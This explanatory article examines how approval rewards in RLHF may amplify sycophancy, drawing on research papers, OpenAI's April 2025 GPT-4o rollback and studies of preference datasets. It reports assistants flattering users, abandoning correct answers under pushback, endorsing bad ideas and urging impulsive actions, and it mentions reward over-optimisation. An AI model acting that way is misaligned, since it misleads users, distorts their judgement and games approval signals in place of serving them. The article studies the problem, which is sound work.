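# How small rewards for approval in AI training grow into strong habits after release

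## What does it mean for a small reward for approval to grow into a large habit?

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, praise or validate a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. One common explanation starts with training, which relies partly on approval signals. These are records of whether people liked an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a choice between two answers. If the signals slightly favor agreeable answers, training may turn that slight preference into a much stronger habit.

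A slight preference for approval can be quite ordinary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one recommends practising the slides a few times, sleeping and not overthinking it. The warmer one acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then recommends practising once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting. The advice is about equally sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 of every 100 people pick the warmer reply. Neither reply misleads anyone, and the warmer one may well be better. But the training data record only which reply people chose, not why, and the same few extra votes could have gone to a reply that called weak slides excellent.

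### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The model then contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of answering. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only this training. It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, federal funds for faith-based organisations and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two tidy sentences.

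Those later stages are post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. The classic recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue the next-word training, but only on questions followed by good answers. The model learns the format of a conversation and the outline of a helpful persona.

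Then come the preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people chose. Developers use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model that they adapt to produce a single score for any answer. In the most widely used version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

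P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

When raters split evenly between two answers, the corresponding score difference is zero. A split of 55 to 45 gives a difference of about 0.2, and a split of 90 to 10 gives about 2.2. A reward model that fits the data well therefore turns a mild preference among raters into a small difference in score, so any exaggeration has to enter afterwards.

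It can enter in the last stage, reinforcement learning. The model in training is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The optimisation strength, written as beta, is how hard the training pushes towards high scores despite that penalty.

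Developers use the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Lambert explains that if training optimises the score too hard, it keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. Lambert lists stock phrases, needless apologies and sycophancy among its common signs in early chat models.

Approval is only one of several rewards used in AI training today. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each reward matters as much as its presence. OpenAI traced the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 partly to a change in this mix.

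### What counts as sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in this kind of test. The assistants also gave kinder feedback on a passage when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, an assistant discussed it as Plath's, although it could name Donne as the author when asked directly. All five models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the patterns are still the standard examples of sycophancy.

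Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not in itself a failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore measures inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing, or failing to challenge, a claim that warrants correction. A language model grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response can be flagged only on the combination of label and rating, so a plain "yes" counts as a success after a true claim and as a failure after a refuted one. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

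A narrower definition is convenient for mathematical work. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider only prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and define a model's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement with the user on those prompts. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe described above.) This gives a well-defined quantity to track through training, but it leaves out praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as whether a model adopts the user's position, and praise as how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. Most of the excess praise in that study went to users' work. A test of agreement could miss this kind of sycophancy, for example if a model corrected every date in a mediocre history essay but still called the essay brilliant.

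Warmth is also different from sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a response sycophantic only when three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the response moves towards that cue; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. A friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition, and empathy that leaves the substance intact does not meet the third. Under this rule, the warm reply to the panicking presenter is not sycophantic, but it would be if it assured the person that the slides were ready without having seen them. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is better treated as a careful proposal than as a proven instrument.

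The distinction is hard to maintain in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 7.60 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 10.98 points when the user had stated a belief. The 3.38-point difference depends on the user's belief, but most of the increase was a general loss of accuracy, which is a different problem. Approval signals alone will not separate good warmth from bad. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and reported being more likely to return.

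In the 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old heir hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The applicants include Saints, who want to help, Schemers, who have plans of their own, and Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Sycophant models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval", and Cotra gave drastic examples, such as a financial adviser that steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look good. Cotra was arguing about what training could produce and had not measured it. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published early tests in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. As Sharma and colleagues describe them, these included multiple-choice questions in which users introduce themselves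 as holding a certain view, such as on politics or philosophy, and models trained with human feedback behaved sycophantically. Perez and later researchers measured a habit rather than the goal Cotra wrote about, and a model can have the habit without having any goal.

### Four ways a small lean can become a large effect

People who say that training or deployment "magnifies" sycophancy may mean any of four processes. These processes can occur together or separately, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

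The debate centres on growth in training, in which the model comes to give agreeable answers more often than the strength of the original preference would suggest. With the 55-to-45 split, a policy that imitated the raters would give the warmer reply 55 times in 100. Reinforcement learning instead raises the score, and the warmer reply always scores higher. If those two replies were the only options and nothing penalised drift, the highest-scoring policy would give the warmer one every time. Real training stops short of that, and how far short depends on the optimisation strength and on how likely the answer was to begin with. To demonstrate this growth, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training, then compare the change with the size of the preference.

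The effect of a habit can grow with the number of users, even if the model doesn't change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, a figure from spring 2025 that is now old. If one user in a thousand received a seriously misleading endorsement in a given week (again an invented rate), half a million people would be affected. A rate that looks negligible in a laboratory can therefore matter a great deal in public. A company could even halve its model's sycophancy, triple its users and end up with more flattered people than before. This calculation doesn't show where the rate came from.

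A model's tendency to agree can also grow within a conversation or over a user's history, as the model receives more information about the user. Many products now personalise answers by adding a user's profile, memories or past conversations to the model's input. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A past conversation from a different persona also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, and a match with the particular user can explain only part of it. Each model received a fixed context and gave one response, so the figure measures the effect of having a history and doesn't show whether agreement rises from one turn to the next. OpenAI reported that user memory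 made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Finally, one model's output can help train the next. OpenAI describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Developers also use models as judges. According to Sharma and colleagues, the preference model behind Claude 2 learned partly from AI judgements. If the older model's answers or judgements lean towards agreement, the newer one may lean the same way before anyone has rated it. Developers' reuse of model output is documented, but finding out whether it passes on sycophancy takes an experiment that varies the older model and keeps the rest of the training the same.

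### What would count against the claim

The claim that small rewards for approval grow into strong habits can fail at several points. It fails at the outset unless agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting answers to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimisation is weak, training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic if this reward gap is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative. The condition is demanding because it concerns prompts where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating answers in three sets of human preference data, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the broad version of the claim, in which people simply reward flattery and models learn to supply it.

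A gap might also exist but have little effect. If sycophancy stayed level as developers optimised more strongly, something else would have to explain the habit. Sharma and colleagues give some reason to look for another source. They found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which points to earlier stages of training. Optimising harder for the preference model's scores then increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They add that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. This one did not, though that alone does not show that it created the habit.

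The "after release" part of the claim depends on the rate of sycophancy differing between testing and use. Developers rely heavily on offline evaluation, in which they run a model on fixed prompts before users see it. If these tests showed the same rate of sycophancy that users later met, sycophancy could still have grown during training, but developers would see it in time to decide what to do about it. Showing a difference requires measuring sycophancy the same way before and after release, on the same version of the model.

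## What happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. In a release note quoted by BGR, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" to the way the model responded and said they made it more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.

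Users began complaining almost at once. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI later acknowledged effects more worrying than flattery, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

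The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a user's message. It replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", as Willison (2025) shows in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem, and other observers said that it had been in the prompt since well before the problem began. The new prompt was a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

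OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it published a longer post-mortem that described the training and the decision to release.

### What went into the update

OpenAI builds an update from many small adjustments, which it tests separately before combining them into one model and evaluating the result. The candidate adjustments for the April update included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. The feedback adjustment added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on the OpenAI Podcast (2025) that training a model to earn more thumbs-ups can make it more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

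A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Such a model would learn from ratings of single answers, whereas the standard kind learns from choices between two. The difference matters for flattery because someone who reads only that their essay is brilliant has no candid review to compare with the praise.

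OpenAI's diagnosis was that the changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal was or how much weight it had lost. A simple calculation shows why the balance could matter so much. Suppose training adds up two rewards, with weight w on the primary one and the rest on thumbs:

Total reward = w × primary reward + (1 − w) × thumbs reward

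Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weight w on the primary reward and 1 − w on the thumbs reward, the candid answer leads by w − 2(1 − w), or 3w − 2, points. It leads by 0.4 points when w is 0.8 and by 0.1 when w is 0.7, but trails by 0.2 when w is 0.6. Two modest changes that are each harmless alone could therefore reverse the direction of training when combined.

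If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the update is an example of an opposing reward failing as much as of a small reward growing. Users' ratings may always have favoured agreeable answers, with little effect while another reward opposed that preference. Lambert thought the thumbs reward had also proved too easy to over-optimise, and argued that reinforcement learning always optimises the simplest reward available. That is too strong as a universal rule, because the weight given to each reward also matters. But a reward that is easy to raise could have more influence than its weight suggests, because the model can gain more from it for the same amount of training.

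OpenAI said less about the other changes. Its evidence about memory was limited to some cases, and it did not explain how fresher data might increase sycophancy. It said that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but none of the tests behind that judgement tracked sycophancy. One change could therefore have made the model much more sycophantic by itself and still have produced good results. The claim that the combination caused the trouble is plausible but weakly supported.

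### Why the flattering version won

Training explains only part of what reached users, because OpenAI also chose among different versions of the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They narrowed these to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions and the company compares what they do. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

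The A/B test was a second round of selection for approval. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use, so it shared much of the new training reward's bias. Choosing a winner this way can increase sycophancy even if the training has not. Suppose five candidate models have A/B scores and levels of sycophancy that are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The model with the highest score will, on average, score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and its sycophancy will average 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. With no correlation, selection would not increase sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to what happened.

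HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff who know the intended personality well talk to the model and judge how it feels. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. According to one member, the team said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI confirmed in its post-mortem that it weighed "the subjective flags of the expert testers" against good test results and went with the results, a decision it called "the wrong call".

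The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The newspaper places this before the release. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but never recorded it as a formal finding. Either way, people at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour before users complained about it, and OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than users' ratings when deciding on the release.

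Chen's later account helps explain how a model could do well with users in a test and then embarrass the company in public. Chen said that only a small fraction of power users flagged the problem and that many ordinary users did not notice it. If most people mildly liked the new manner and a few strongly disliked it, the average rating could still have gone up. Such ratings also measure whether people enjoyed an answer, so an answer that pleased a user with a bad business plan would count as a success.

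Lambert called the flattering model a simple error of training and evaluation, disagreeing with well-respected people in the field who had concluded that OpenAI wanted such a model and withdrew it only because of the reaction. The people who shape models' behaviour at the leading laboratories had indicated to Lambert that user retention was not "remotely on their radar". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the OpenAI podcast that the company did not optimise for time spent but did care about long-term retention, as a sign that the product was useful. These measures could have favoured flattery even if OpenAI did not intend it.

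### The version that came back

The model that OpenAI restored in the rollback was still sycophantic, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026. OpenAI chose a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had criticised more than HH, saying in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". eWeek also traced the problem to the 27 March update.

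This complicates the usual account, in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the model began to flatter them. If that reward was new in HH, it cannot have caused the sycophancy of GG. It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. In its explanation of 29 April, OpenAI described them as feedback it generally used to teach its models. Three days later, it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. OpenAI may have used the same data less directly before, but it has not said so.

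OpenAI had certainly been using another approval signal for longer. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the company had trained GPT-4o from the start. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). According to the report, early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

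That success led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model said the effect on daily use was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". These are recollections from unnamed people, and daily use can rise for many reasons. Still, the recollections suggest that OpenAI had been selecting for users' approval through several updates, and that the result became obvious with HH.

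The longer history also limits how much harm one can attribute to HH. In March 2025, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. HH was fully live for only about three days before the rollback began, and hundreds of millions of people then used GG. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

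### What OpenAI promised to change

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to experts' hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. OpenAI had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to explain future updates and their known limitations.

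In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed OpenAI's candour but thought its remedies too weak. Mowshowitz would have let the expert testers stop a launch unless someone could persuade them to approve it. More fundamentally, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought including any thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. A sycophancy test can catch a flattering model before release, but training on those ratings would still push the next candidate in the same direction, and perhaps towards other faults that no test covers.

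OpenAI kept training on users' feedback, but told the Journal that it had adjusted the process so that these signals would not become too powerful. In December 2025, however, Altman sent staff a memo calling for ChatGPT to improve through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed by then that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on this feedback and could keep the benefits.

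OpenAI's record on openness is mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* for June 2025 list known limitations of a new voice mode, such as unexpected variations in pitch. They also record that OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This was quicker and more systematic than waiting for complaints on social media, though the note does not connect the flags with sycophancy. Notes on later style changes are less detailed. In February 2026, OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.2 Instant as "more measured and grounded in tone" and listed no limitations. The notes for that update and for the style updates of the next few months give no sycophancy scores, so readers cannot tell from them whether a change in tone also changed how often the model agreed with false claims.

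### How much the case can prove

The April update is strong evidence that a model can please users in an A/B test and still be sycophantic enough for its maker to withdraw it. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published neither the reward weights nor any ablations, which are experiments that retrain the model with one ingredient removed. A full test of the three main changes, to feedback, memory and data, would need eight models, one for each combination. Running the same sycophancy test on all eight would show what each change did alone and whether combining them made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had already tested many of its adjustments separately, so it may have had some of these models.

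The case also doesn't clearly support the idea that a *small* reward grows into a large habit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that teams examining HH traced the problem to training, where they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. This suggests that the reward was substantial but doesn't establish it, because a weight can be too heavy for its purpose and still be a minor part of the total. Users may have favoured agreeable answers only slightly, while OpenAI gave that preference a great deal of influence over the model. A large change in behaviour would then be much less surprising than if both the preference and its influence had been small.

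OpenAI also did not publish a measurement of the habit. Screenshots of absurd praise show that HH could flatter, but not how often it did so or how much more often than GG. Without a rate for each version on the same prompts, nobody can compare the growth in sycophancy with the size of the reward. John Pressman, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained at the time that the post-mortem lacked the detail to tell a deployment mistake from a far more serious failure. His complaint still holds for the training, but it is too harsh on the release decision, since OpenAI described the warnings it had and why it overrode them.

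More of the record may come out through the courts. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October eight states sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations about the company's purpose. The reward weights for HH and GG, and the two models' scores on a common test of sycophancy, would show more about how the habit grew.

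## Where does the reward for approval come from, and how small is it?

OpenAI has never published how strongly its users' ratings favoured flattery, but researchers can study other preference data before any model trains on them. In these data, people usually have a modest preference for agreement. Of two answers, they pick the one that sides more with the user roughly 52 to 59 times in 100. It is harder to tell whether they still do so when the user is wrong, and the evidence differs between groups of raters.

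### What agreement was worth in Anthropic's data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, better written and closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated a weight for each feature:

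P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Here f is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and w is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in score split into one part per feature. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers held back for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured much of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

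No single feature of an answer moved its chance of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. If matching beliefs raised the chance by the full 6 points, an answer that did so would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24 in a reward model.

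But when the user is wrong, two answers can't be equal in every other way, because the one that agrees is less truthful than the one that corrects. The regression showed that people rewarded truthfulness too, so a false but agreeable answer gains from agreeing and loses from being untrue. An average over all 15,000 pairs, many of which may have contained no mistake, can't show which effect is larger when the user is wrong.

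Sharma and colleagues therefore tested answers to mistaken users, with 266 misconceptions that ranged from easy ("sound can travel through a vacuum") to hard ("the sun is yellow when viewed from space"). Crowdworkers, who had no internet access and were judging answers to someone else's beliefs, compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

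The preference model behind Claude 2 also usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the sycophantic answer won 95% of the time, which may reflect the value of an explanation as much as of agreement. The researchers had made the sycophantic answers unusually strong by selecting each one from 4,096 attempts, so the test shows that a convincing false answer can outscore a true one, but doesn't measure how often ordinary agreement would.

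### Three datasets with different results

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a much larger comparison by applying their test for inappropriate agreement to three collections of human choices. One was HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Another was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, where the paired answers usually come from two different models. The newest was Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

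The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and graded the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They used a language model to place every answer on the study's seven-step scale of agreement. They then counted how often the answer people chose was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
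|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The larger margin in HH-RLHF therefore reflects fewer ties rather than a stronger preference. The direction was the same in every dataset when two other language models were used as graders.

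These totals include many cases in which the user was right and deserved agreement, so the table splits them by the validity of the user's claim. It shows the margin, in percentage points, for six of the kinds of claim that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
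| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement fell from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the more challenging answer to an invalid moral claim, while Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement most strongly on those claims, by 23.4 points. Higher stakes had no consistent effect either. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

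Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results "weaken the simple causal story" in which annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is a fair reading of the three datasets. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, chosen answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

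The Chatbot Arena result still matters because its voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions. The paired choices that OpenAI collected from ChatGPT users are more like those votes than like Community Alignment's annotations. A company that trains on its own users' choices may therefore find a stronger preference for misplaced agreement than the average across the three datasets.

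### How agreement with true claims can reward agreement with false ones

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. In an invented dataset, users are right in 90 of every 100 examples, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of those. In the ten examples where users are wrong, raters choose it only 40% of the time. Overall, the agreeing answer wins 58% of the time. A reward model that could not distinguish true claims from false ones would score agreement higher in both cases, even though raters preferred corrections when users were wrong.

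How often a reward model scores agreement with a mistake above a correction depends on how well it detects errors. Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average score (a positive reward gap) on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most of the rest.

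The test counts prompts but doesn't measure the size of the gap, and a model would not normally write equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers. The test also can't show what caused the gaps. A reward model might have learned to score agreement higher in general, or it might have failed to identify the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices they graded, so their study can't settle this either.

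The reward for approval can come from a language model as well as from human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the instructions rewarded agreement anyway.

### What people reward when the subject is their own life

Many of the claims in these datasets are about facts. People also ask AI systems about quarrels with partners, friends and colleagues, where they have more reason to want support. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford studied such conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026.

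The study's best-known figure describes models rather than raters. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying figures are percentage-point differences from a human baseline, not relative increases. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. The human baseline there was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Some press reports give slightly different numbers because they rely on the 2025 preprint, which reported 50% and had 1,604 participants instead of 2,405.

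Three experiments measured how people respond to such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had blamed in a dilemma, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and they were 13% more inclined to return in the experiments that reported this as a percentage. These are relative changes in average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In the live conversations, the difference in quality was 0.46 points. Based on the reported margin of error, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the sycophantic group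 would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59 times in 100. By this rough calculation, the advantage is about the same size as the preference for agreeable answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

The effect on participants' judgement was larger. After the live conversations, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

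The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as implicit support. The results therefore can't show whether participants would still prefer flattery to a tactful reply that sided with them on some points but not others. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may respond differently to criticism.

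Ratings from everyday use point the same way, though less clearly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision to the model. The pattern was similar across subjects. Not all of these conversations were sycophantic, but in those that could distort a user's beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism.

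This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Users rated whole conversations, and they chose which ones to rate. Someone who asks for a complete breakup message and gets one may give a thumbs-up because the model did as they asked.

Anthropic's researchers also checked whether a preference model for training Claude had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring answer. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. The preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that raw user ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

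### Why people reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The rater may find the answer kinder, because it offers emotional support or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and believe the answer is correct. Giving raters better information could help with a shared misconception, but it would do little when the rater already knows the user is wrong and prefers the kinder answer.

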